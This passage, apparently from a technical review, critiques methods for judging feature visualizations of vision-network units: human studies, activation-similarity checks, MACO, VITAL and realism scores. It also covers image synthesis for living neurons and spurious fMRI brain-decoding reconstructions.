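That study didn't ask anyone to predict an activation. The researchers measured how similar the raters' descriptions were, but raters can agree on the wrong description if a prior adds the same familiar object to every picture. In the forced-choice task, a diffusion model that draws realistic surroundings would make the references look more like the query photographs, and so might raise the score without being more faithful to the unit.

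Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between their 10 experts and 13 lay participants ($p = 0.44$), though groups this small could easily hide a moderate one. The experts, too, did better with photographs. In the occlusion study, the researchers themselves did slightly better than online participants. The same research group also reproduced the advantage of photographs with online participants. These experiments measure what people learn from looking at a set of pictures for a few seconds, not what an expert could learn by studying one unit for weeks with other tools, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curve detectors.

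The hardest objection to settle is that many units respond to several unrelated things, so no picture of a single unit could explain it well. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the difficult channels tended to have varied reference images, or features that matched no human concept. Among the 835 networks, those whose units varied most in score had a separate group of units just above chance. In the study of scale, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that looking at single units can't be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance, but they accept that this doesn't rule out networks that spread a feature over many units.

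A good score also doesn't show that a unit has only one function. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the nine references can include both. A participant shown a car and a bowl of soup will choose the car without knowing what cats and cars have in common.

If mixed units were the main problem, directions found by a sparse autoencoder should be easier to predict than the original units. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues tried two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in the automated scores. Wider layers did have higher scores, as expected if extra units reduce the mixing of features, but width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. The autoencoder result could mean that these directions are also mixed, or that the test is too easy to show the improvement. The scoring program, like most of the human trials, used only the most extreme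 photographs, so repeating the comparison with photographs from the 99th percentile would help distinguish these explanations.

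## Measurements inside the network and automated scores

An experimenter can also test a visualization by running it through the network and recording how the layers respond, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the image. If a synthesized cat activates the "cat" output for the same reasons as photographs of cats, the earlier layers should respond similarly to both. Geirhos and colleagues based a sanity check on this idea.

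### Comparing activations layer by layer

The idea came from one of the networks they had altered to mislead feature visualization. They added a classifier to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during activation maximization, and it classified 99.5 percent of new images correctly. The network used this classification to switch what a class output responded to. The output responded to feathers in photographs but to donuts during activation maximization, so its visualization showed a donut. Ordinary networks have no such switch, but they might still process the two kinds of image along different paths.

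For one class and one layer, the check works like this:

1. Collect photographs that the network classifies correctly, and several visualizations of the class output.
2. Record every activation in the layer for each image.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the activations for two photographs of the class ($r_{\text{same}}$), for photographs of two different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and for a photograph and a visualization of the class ($r_{\text{vis}}$), averaging each over many pairs.
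4. Rescale the result so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.12 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The score is $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, so in this layer the visualization is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than an airplane photograph is.

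Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to GoogLeNet, using ten random classes and ten visualizations per class made with the 2017 recipe. The scores stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Some rise near the end is inevitable, because the search raises the class output, which the network computes from the last layers. Geirhos and colleagues add that even a high correlation in those layers doesn't prove that the activations arose along the same path.

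They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten class outputs in one network with one recipe, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

The layout of the pictures may also have lowered the scores. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions), and the check compares them position by position. A visualization with cat eyes all over the frame would differ from a photograph of one centred cat, even if both contained the same features. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would separate differences in content from differences in layout.

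Scores in early layers can also be unstable, because photographs of the same class are hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes. If the two baselines differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

They also considered whether the visualizations failed only because such images are unusual inputs. They recomputed the baselines with two other photo collections, including NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Same-class photographs within each collection were still more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. But this control compares unusual photographs with equally unusual ones, whereas the original check compares a synthesized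 image with a photograph. A closer control would compare ordinary photographs with cut-out objects on a plain background.

### When a faithful picture should score low

Such cut-outs would also show how much a picture loses by leaving out the usual surroundings. Suppose a "lawn mower" output ignores grass, and an earlier layer has 100 units. Every mower photograph activates the same ten mower units and ten grass units, and photographs of another class activate twenty different ones. Setting active units to 1 and the rest to 0 gives these results:

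| Picture | Correlation with mower photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mower alone | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Grass alone | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Photograph of the other class | −0.25 | 0 |

The picture of the mower alone is the faithful one, but it gets a lower score than the picture that adds an irrelevant lawn. It also gets the same score as a picture of grass, which doesn't activate the output. Geirhos and colleagues give a similar example, where a unit responds to grass but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. That picture would pass the check because the training photographs of cows also contain grass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient.

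The mower example suggests that passing the test isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either, at least if passing means scoring close to 1. A picture that isolates a cause should differ from photographs in the layers that represent context.

But missing context is unlikely to explain scores near zero. Even if only two of the twenty active units responded to the mower and the other eighteen to grass, a picture of the mower alone would score 0.43. To score near zero, a visualization would probably also have to activate many units that photographs of the class do not, or activate the right units in the wrong places. The GoogLeNet result is therefore good evidence that these visualizations are strange inputs to most of the network, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong causes.

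### MACO

Several newer methods try to make synthesized images less strange to the network. MACO, by Fel and colleagues, does this by keeping the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its ImageNet average and searching only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Bigl[a\bigl(T(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image, and $T$ is a random transformation. The only transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that keep about a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues vary the phase because people rely more on phase than on strength to recognize objects. They also use the gradients from the search to make a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that the search changed least.

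The MACO paper evaluates 500 class visualizations for each of three networks, two of them vision transformers. One of its scores, plausibility, measures how far a visualization's activations in the intermediate layers are from those of photographs of its class, and in this respect resembles the similarity check. The distances were 1,097 to 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 to 1,837 for the 2017 recipe.

For the human study, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. As in the 2021 occlusion study, participants chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. One group saw visualizations from the 2017 recipe, two saw MACO's (one with the transparency mask and one without), and a fourth saw none. Each participant answered 57 questions covering 19 classes on three networks.

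The odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with masked MACO pictures as with no pictures, and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. If people were right 60 percent of the time without pictures, they would be right 75 percent of the time with masked MACO pictures and 79 percent with unmasked ones. MACO also did significantly better than the 2017 recipe, which did not differ significantly from showing no pictures.

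This is a real improvement, but people could achieve it without learning anything specific about the network. The units were class outputs such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", so someone who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. Giving another group only the word "broccoli" would show whether the visualizations help more than the class name alone. The study didn't include such a group, or one that saw photographs.

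In a pilot study with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations were right 83 percent of the time, because one of the patches often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object. They say that MACO helps people understand deeper models, but they chose an analysis that assumes MACO's advantage was the same for all three networks. The analysis therefore doesn't show how much MACO helped with the vision transformer in particular, the hardest network for participants to predict.

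### Feature Accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. With $f_\ell(x)$ for the activations in an early layer, the search maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert$$

averaged over random crops and added noise. The program applies the same transformation to both images before comparing them. Measuring the distance in pixels instead allowed faint patterns to spread over the whole picture, because each pixel needed to change only slightly.

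With a suitable $\lambda$, the resulting images scored higher than photographs on a version of the similarity check. The researchers made 1,751 images for 50 GoogLeNet classes. On average, the images' activations correlated more strongly with those for photographs of the same class than the photographs' activations correlated with each other. The comparison excluded each image's starting photograph. The paper calls these images "super-natural".

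A picture can score above 1 by being typical of its class. Suppose each photograph's activations combine a pattern shared by the whole class with independent individual variation, and the shared pattern accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of $\rho$, but the shared pattern alone has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each of them. If $\rho = 0.30$, then $\sqrt{\rho}$ is about 0.55, and with a different-class correlation of 0.10 the scaled score would be about 2.2. The shared pattern includes the usual background, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that a picture explains the class output better than a photograph does.

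The starting photograph supplies much of the naturalness. In the paper's random-weights control, randomizing some layers moved the images towards seemingly random targets. As the researchers randomized more layers, the distance penalty dominated and the search stopped changing the starting photograph, which showed a junco, a kind of bird. The method therefore passes the control in the usual sense, because its output changes with the weights, but it also returns a natural image of a bird when the network has lost most of what it learned.

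The added content can mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the search added bus-like features even though the iguana had strongly inhibited that output. They recommend masking the result with an attribution heatmap, so that it shows only areas where the original photograph activated the unit.

The human study tested 50 units from an inner layer. For each unit, the team picked an image crop that activated it strongly but whose activations across the layer were unlike those for the unit's strongest dataset example. Participants then chose between two new crops that were both similar to the selected one, only one of which activated the unit. This is harder than the usual forced-choice task because participants can't find the answer from general resemblance to the selected crop.

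People were right 58.4 percent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 percent with the strongest dataset example and 50.3 percent without an explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation ($p = 0.021$), but also standard errors of about 5 points, which would make a difference of 2.5 points meaningless. Those errors match what one would get if each participant had answered a single question, since $0.5/\sqrt{98} \approx 0.05$. If everyone answered all 50, the errors would be nearer 1 point and the significance test would be believable. (The paper also gives 298 participants, although its three groups add up to 293.)

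Even then, the advantage may not extend to other units. Accentuation gave the best result for 22 units, the dataset example for 14, and *no explanation* for 17, including ties. The comparison also put dataset examples at a disadvantage, because the team deliberately selected crops unlike the example shown. A set of varied photographs might have done better.

### VITAL

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, tries to give the synthesized image a distribution of activations in each channel similar to that of 50 reference images, instead of using activation maximization. For a class output, the references are random training photographs of the class. For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most.

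The program sorts a channel's activations from largest to smallest, both for the synthesized image and for each reference, and averages the references rank by rank. If $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest activation for the synthesized image and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ the average for the references, the search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(z_{(i)} - \bar z'_{(i)}\bigr)^2$$

summed over channels and layers. Imagine a channel with four positions, where the references average 9, 1, 0 and 0. A synthesized image that repeats the same motif three times might produce 9, 9, 8 and 0, giving a loss of 32. To lower it, the search has to remove two copies of the motif. Sorting discards position, so the match controls how much of a feature appears but not where. Görgün and colleagues connect this loss of local detail with unrealistic structures, as in their picture of a Persian cat.

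They point out that matching activations also adds background to the picture. For inner neurons, they therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, which is an attribution method's estimate of how much that activation contributed to the neuron being visualized. Grass behind a bird should then have little influence on the picture for a neuron that detects beaks.

For class outputs, the main results omit this step, so the objective contains no term for the class output. In ResNet-50, the matched layers all come before the final weights that compute the class scores. The picture therefore depends on the earlier layers and the reference photographs, but not on those weights. If someone swapped the final weights for "tiger" and "Maltese dog", the same tiger photographs would still produce the same picture of a tiger.

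Görgün and colleagues tried adding relevance to class outputs. The resulting pictures for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, focused on the cap and the colour of its spore print, while the version without relevance showed more of the mushroom. They describe a trade-off between making pictures that people can interpret and being faithful to the network's exact reasoning.

The table below compares their results on ResNet-50. FID measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, and lower is better. The last column gives the share of images to which CLIP assigned the intended class. DeepInversion is an older method that maximizes the class score and matches activation statistics.

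| Images | Labelled correctly by ResNet-50 | FID | Labelled correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched photographs that activate those neurons, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. A program measured how similar the descriptions were to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL did best in a separate forced-choice study modelled on one by Fel and colleagues.

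The three tasks test whether pictures are clear, which was the stated aim, but they are weak tests of faithfulness. VITAL builds its class pictures from photographs of the named class, and an ordinary photograph of a tiger would presumably suggest the word "tiger" even better. It builds its neuron pictures from the same kind of patches that people then compared them with.

### Judging a method by what it optimizes

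If a method is designed to match natural activations, a good match shows that its search succeeded. It doesn't show that the picture identifies what drives the unit, since a random photograph of the class would match just as well without any search.

VITAL's FID illustrates the problem. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "aligned with our objective", and on ResNet-50 that objective nearly guarantees a low FID. FID uses the activations just before the class scores. The network computes these by averaging each channel of the last block over all positions. VITAL matches the sorted activations of those same channels, which also matches their averages.

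Feature Accentuation is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because its objective penalizes distance in one early layer, while the check covers the whole network. The objective does not build in the method's results in later layers against photographs other than the starting one. But an unmodified photograph still sets a baseline of 1, so only the difference from that baseline could be evidence about the search.

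A more independent test would measure something the method did not optimize, such as whether the "lawn mower" output falls when the experimenter erases the grass from the finished picture.

### Activation reached

*IntActEval* (Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for synthesized images, following the same researchers' earlier score for heatmaps. The paper defines a faithful visualization as one that maximizes its unit's activation, and it ranks methods using the network's own activations. Across seven convolutional networks, the plain search and a version that adds random noise to the image at each step ranked as the most faithful of five methods.

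This ranking is close to a consequence of the definition. If a constraint limits the search to a set of images $C$, then

$$\max_{x \in C} a(x) \le \max_{x} a(x)$$

so a constrained search can win only if the unconstrained one fails to find its maximum. Fel and colleagues saw the same effect when they took MACO apart. Removing the mask, the crops and the noise raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7, while FID worsened from 211 to 325.

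Gathers and colleagues count an image as faithful if it activates the unit, a condition that even static meets. They rate dataset examples as less faithful because photographs can't activate the unit as strongly as feature visualizations can. They also object that a generator adds layers to the network, so the picture explains a slightly different model. But anyone can still test the picture fairly by running it through the original network without the generator.

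Activation is most useful for detecting failed searches. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images of 90 inner neurons with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. They estimated the chance that a random synthesized image activates the neuron more than a random photograph from this set. The chance was 31 percent for the 2017 recipe, 26 percent for MACO and 56 percent for VITAL. The first two methods are designed to maximize activation, but their images usually activated the neuron less than the photographs did, so any odd features in those images might reflect a poor search rather than the neuron.

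### Realism

FID runs two sets of images through a network and compares the averages $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $S_1, S_2$ of their activations:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2\,(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID therefore gives better scores to sets of pictures that reproduce the correlations in photographs. Pictures of mowers without lawns contain less grass on average than photographs of mowers, so adding lawns would improve their FID whether or not the output responds to grass. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may have to differ from natural images, especially to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse.

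The ranking can also depend on which network computes the score. For visualizations of ConvNeXt, MACO has a better (lower) FID than the 2017 recipe when FID uses ResNet-50's activations (370 versus 454), but a slightly worse one when it uses ConvNeXt's own (63 versus 60). The order also flips for one of the two vision transformers that Görgün and colleagues tested.

MACO's plausibility score has a related weakness. Removing the transparency mask worsened the score by 46 points, and then removing the noise worsened it by another 27, yet Fel and colleagues describe the mask's effect as insignificant. The mask only hides part of the finished picture when the program displays it, so the score at least partly measures presentation.

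### Transfer and recognition by other models

A transfer score is the share of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Six classifiers recognized 48 to 97 percent of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and 20 to 64 percent of those from the 2017 recipe. The CLIP score in the VITAL comparison works the same way.

Both can help detect patterns that work only as adversarial noise for one network, but they penalize a picture that accurately shows a peculiarity of the network under study. In the trojaned ResNet-50, a smiley emoji caused the output "bullfrog". A faithful picture of that trigger shouldn't cause the same output in a clean classifier, and CLIP would presumably match it to a smiley. The picture is interesting because it doesn't transfer. Conversely, classifiers trained on ImageNet may rely on the same backgrounds, so a picture of the background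 could transfer well.

CLIP can label synthesized images more accurately than real ones. For one vision transformer, it correctly labelled 68.2 percent of VITAL's images but only 64.8 percent of photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. This suggests that VITAL's images are very typical of their classes. Görgün and colleagues reasonably use the score as a measure of general perceptual quality.

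The published results also depend heavily on settings. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers recognized 82 to 97 percent of the images that MACO made for a ResNetV2. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 recognized only 29 percent of the images that MACO made for that same network, and 2 percent at a higher resolution. Both results could be correct, because the networks and the search software differed. But each team found its own method better than the established ones, and a comparison by people who had developed none of them would be more convincing.

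### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers can test a score by deliberately making an explanation worse and checking whether the score drops. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this for text explanations in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. A text explanation such as "dogs" implies a label for every image, either "dog" or "not dog", and a score measures how well these labels agree with the neuron's activations. When the researchers removed correct labels in one test and added wrong ones in another, many common scores hardly changed.

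Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 images in a collection that contain dogs, and those images are labelled "dog". If half the labels are removed, every image that still has a label activates the neuron, so the share of labelled images that activate it stays at 100 percent and does not detect the missing labels. If 100 other images are wrongly labelled "dog" instead, every image that activates the neuron still has a label, so the share of activating images that are labelled stays at 100 percent and does not detect the wrong labels.

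The same two tests would work for pictures. After checking on photographs which elements the unit responds to and which it ignores, the experimenter could erase an element it responds to or add one it ignores. A good measure of faithfulness should fall in both cases. Judging by their definitions, the scores should behave roughly as follows.

| Score | After erasing a real cause | After adding familiar but irrelevant context |
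|---|---|---|
| Activation reached | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Realism | Falls if photographs usually contain the cause | Can improve |
| Transfer or recognition by CLIP | Falls if the other model uses the cause too | Can improve |
| Similarity check | Falls if photographs usually contain the cause | Can improve |

None of these scores would reliably detect an added element, such as the lawn under the mower. Averaging them wouldn't help, because three of them can err in the same direction. Detecting an added element would require a score based on the control that removes the depicted elements one at a time.

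Researchers could also test the automated scores on the trojaned network, since people have already tried to find its triggers from nine sets of pictures. They could compute each score for those pictures and check whether it predicts how often people picked the right trigger.

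## Evidence from living neurons and brain decoding

Neuroscientists synthesize preferred images for neurons in living animals, using much the same generators and penalties as those used on artificial networks. They then show each image to the animal and record how strongly the neuron fires. Brain decoding uses generative models to turn a person's brain activity into a picture of what that person saw. Researchers in both fields have had to ask how much of a picture comes from the brain and how much from the generator.

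A program can't compute the gradient of a living neuron's firing. So experimenters either search for images by trial and error, using the firing as the score, or train an artificial network to predict the neuron's firing and run the search on that network instead.

### Searching with the neuron's own firing

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, took the first route with the generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used in 2016. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, in six macaques. Each experiment went like this:

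1. Start with 40 codes whose images are random grey textures.
2. Show each image for a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a fixed point, and count the neuron's spikes.
3. Keep the ten codes that produced the strongest firing, and make 30 new ones by recombining and randomly altering the previous codes.
4. Repeat for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

The response to the synthesized images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The team also kept showing fixed reference images, such as faces, places and line drawings. Responses to these stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active overall.

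The best synthesized image significantly beat the best reference image in 24 experiments and lost in one. In the other 21, the difference was not significant. The collections of natural images were small, with 108 images in some cases and 2,550 in others, so a larger one might have contained a better photograph.

For one neuron, searches on three different days all produced a brown object topped by a pinkish region with dark spots. Five of the ten natural images that activated the neuron most showed the head and torso of a monkey. The spots are unlikely to be an accident of one search, but all three searches used the same generator, so the prior could still have contributed.

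The closest thing to ground truth came from a seventh monkey. Neurons in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, typically respond to edges at a particular orientation, and experimenters can measure that orientation separately with striped patterns. In six experiments, the orientations in the synthesized images had an average correlation of 0.59 with those measurements, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. Ponce and colleagues computed this only for the part of the image within each neuron's receptive field, the area of the visual field where it responds directly. That part was about 0.8 degrees wide in an image 3 degrees wide, or roughly 7 percent of the picture. The rest could affect the firing only indirectly, but the generator still had to fill it, and a viewer couldn't tell from the finished picture which part was in the receptive field.

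The team also tested whether the synthesized images predict responses to new photographs. For each synthesized image, they ranked photographs by how similar their activations were in a late layer of AlexNet, then showed the monkeys the ten nearest, ten from the middle and the ten farthest. The neurons responded most to the nearest group. This test has the same weakness as the extreme query photographs in the human studies, because the groups differed in almost everything. For one neuron, the nearest matches were cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest were places and objects with long straight edges.

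### Searching in a model of the neuron

Experiments on mice used the second approach, with a weak prior and no generator. Researchers recorded how more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice responded to 5,000 grey photographs. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict these responses and ran activation maximization on it, blurring the image slightly after each step. Over the following days, they showed the resulting images to the mice and recorded from the same neurons. This second recording is essential because an image might activate the network through a quirk that the brain doesn't share.

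For each of 150 neurons in one mouse, the team searched 5,000 new photographs for the most exciting patch and matched it to the synthesized image in size, position and contrast. The synthesized image produced the stronger response in 114 neurons. The difference was significant in 52 of these, while 11 other neurons responded significantly more to the patch. The synthesized image also produced a stronger response than the best striped patch, the textbook stimulus for V1, in 131 of the 150 neurons. The team had selected neurons that responded reliably and that its models predicted reasonably well, so the results may be worse for other neurons.

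Many of these images contained sharp corners and checkerboards. Most viewers would dismiss a checkerboard in a visualization of an artificial unit as an artifact of the gradient. The recordings show that images with such details can excite the neurons more than smooth stripes do, but they don't show that the details caused the stronger response.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network in the same way for V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques. They report driving activity at recording sites beyond "naturally occurring levels", but how impressive this is depends on the comparison images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a public dataset of V4 recordings with synthesized images of this kind. Its comparison set was 640 grey images of computer-rendered objects pasted onto random natural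 backgrounds. Ordinary photographs might evoke stronger or weaker responses than these images.

Bashivan and colleagues also synthesized images meant to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. This directly tests whether an image is specific to its target. They call the resulting control unprecedented but not yet perfect.

None of these results shows which parts of an image matter. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* gets closer by synthesizing variants of a neuron's most exciting image that should excite it about as much. As controls, the researchers changed the original image in random directions, keeping the pixel differences smaller than those of any variant. The controls produced only 55 percent of the response that the variants did. So a small change can reduce the response much more than a larger one, and comparing the variants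 shows which changes barely affect it.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* searched for the images that excite neurons in macaque V1 and V4 least, as well as those that excite them most, by synthesizing images and by using its models to screen more than a million natural ones. It argues that for neurons that respond to most images in a graded way, weak responses can reveal selectivity that the strongest ones don't.

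### Two generators on the same neurons

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran the equivalent of a prior swap on living neurons. They ran two searches at the same time for the same recording site, one using the 2016 generator, here called DeePSim, and the other using BigGAN. They mixed the images from both searches so that any drift in the recording would affect them equally.

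BigGAN's images are much more realistic, with an FID of 10 against ImageNet photographs, compared with 197 for DeePSim. BigGAN is also more restrictive. When Wang and Ponce used both generators to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim's copies were far more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce objects whatever the target was.

The analysis kept 154 paired sessions from two macaques. A search counted as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly above its level in the first rounds.

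| Area, from early to late | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Either BigGAN, the more realistic prior, couldn't generate the images that V1 neurons respond to, or the search couldn't find them. Someone who had only BigGAN might have wrongly concluded that these neurons have no preferred image.

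In the inferior temporal cortex, the two generators did about equally well but produced very different pictures. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, yet the average firing rates did not differ significantly. DeePSim's picture shows that neither the bird nor the grass is needed for a strong response. Someone who saw only BigGAN's picture could easily mistake the site for a bird detector. Wang and Ponce think the site responds to a curved edge found in both pictures, which is the bird's neck in BigGAN's.

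That is plausible, but the general evidence for shared features is weak. Wang and Ponce used another network's activations to measure how alike the two pictures were. The average similarity was 0.414 for pictures from the same site and 0.397 for pictures from different sites, with standard deviations of about 0.08. If the similarities follow bell curves, a same-site pair would be more alike than a different-site pair only about 56 percent of the time. A measure of the whole image may understate the importance of a small shared edge. Wang and Ponce also mapped which regions of each picture best predicted the firing, and these maps overlapped more for the same site (median correlation 0.13, against 0.004 for different sites). But such maps locate the important content without identifying it. Showing the curved edge alone, and the bird with its neck straightened, would test the claim directly.

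Even when DeePSim's and BigGAN's images produced equal average firing rates in the inferior temporal cortex, the timing of the responses differed. DeePSim's images produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds on. Two pictures could likewise have the same activation score but drive a unit in different ways.

Even before any search, BigGAN's images excited neurons in all three areas more than DeePSim's did. A strong response to a realistic picture can therefore be partly due to what the generator produces by default.

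Wang and Ponce also altered the code of the final BigGAN image along 10 to 20 directions, keeping the visible changes similar in size. In experiments where the original search had strongly raised the firing rate, 342 of 660 directions changed the firing significantly. The other 318 changed the image without detectably affecting the firing. Some of these may have changed details that the generator supplied and that don't affect the neuron, although noisy recordings can also hide an effect.

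The two generators differ in architecture and training as well as realism, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which difference mattered. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) uses large diffusion models to study the human visual cortex, and *MindPilot* (2026) combines a diffusion model with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The images from both methods also need to be compared with images generated under other priors.

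### Reconstructing what a person saw

In brain decoding, a person looks at photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. A regression model learns to predict, from this activity, the features that an artificial network computes for the same photographs. For a new scan, a generator turns the predicted features into a picture. Recent methods use CLIP features and a diffusion model, and their pictures can look strikingly like the photographs people saw.

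Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two of these methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had been evaluated on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans. They compared both methods with iCNN, an older method that optimizes an image to match translated features from a classifier.

They first switched to Deeprecon, a dataset whose training and test photographs come from different categories. The two diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, but the pictures no longer matched what people had seen. Even when someone had looked at a simple geometric shape, the output was a realistic image of something else. Deeprecon is also much smaller, with 1,200 training photographs, so a lack of data may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but iCNN kept working with the same data.

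The most striking test removed the brain signal. StableDiffusionReconstruction's developers had generated five pictures for each photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test photographs, which destroyed the link between activity and image, and followed the same procedure. They still got convincing matches. These are selected examples, so they show that a match can happen and not how often. (Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected pictures this way, and a later report replaced the selection with a random choice of three pictures out of five.)

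A match is less surprising because many photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset are alike. Their descriptions fell into about 40 clusters, and a single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", could sum up each one. Many test photographs closely resembled training photographs in both subject and layout. If each attempt landed at random in one of 40 equally common clusters, five attempts would include the right one about 12 percent of the time.

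Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the translation could handle new subject matter by leaving one cluster at a time out of training, then checking whether the translated features were closest to the correct cluster. Accuracy fell sharply in every cluster and was often 0 percent, below the 2.5 percent expected from guessing. It was much higher in a control that used the same number of training photographs but left out no cluster. This comparison is stronger evidence than the change of dataset because it holds the amount of data constant.

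The mathematics explains why. In ridge regression, a standard linear method, the predicted features for a new scan are

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the features of the training photographs and the brain activity determines only the weights $m_i$. A model trained on nothing but giraffes and airplanes will turn any scan, including a shuffled one, into some combination of giraffe and airplane features. The diffusion model then renders the combination as a sharp photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, spreading the same amount of training data over more clusters eventually cured it, and the number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

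The usual accuracy score hides the problem. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the true photograph than to another one from the test set. Suppose there are $k$ equally common categories, and the method can tell categories apart with accuracy $q$ but knows nothing about differences within a category. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

When $q = 1$, this is 75 percent with two categories and almost 99 percent with 40, even though the method could not tell one giraffe photograph from another.

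Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators with a photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain data. The diffusion methods returned pictures that had the right subject but didn't look like the original, while iCNN came close to it. So the diffusion methods would not have produced an accurate picture even if the features had been decoded perfectly from the brain.

They conclude that the realistic reconstructions are mostly classification into familiar categories, plus spurious detail from the diffusion model. The evidence supports this for the two methods on this dataset, but the critics are not neutral, since iCNN and Deeprecon come from an earlier study by members of the same group. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) reanalyzes another study, on reconstructing mental images, but Shirakawa and Kamitani worked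 on that paper too, so it isn't an independent check.

### Which tests carry over

Experimenters can compare a decoded image with the one the person saw, but a neuron's preferred image has no original to compare it with. If the person saw a photograph of a lawn mower, a decoder that adds a lawn around it will often be right, whereas the same lawn in a feature visualization would suggest that the unit responds to grass. The failure rates from brain decoding therefore don't indicate how often feature visualizations mislead, but two of the decoding tests can be adapted for them.

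In experiments like those of Ponce and colleagues, the experimenter could shuffle the firing rates among the images in each round before passing them to the search. This would show what emerges without the neuron's guidance, just as running a prior without the activation term does. Any motif that also appeared in the real run would be suspect.

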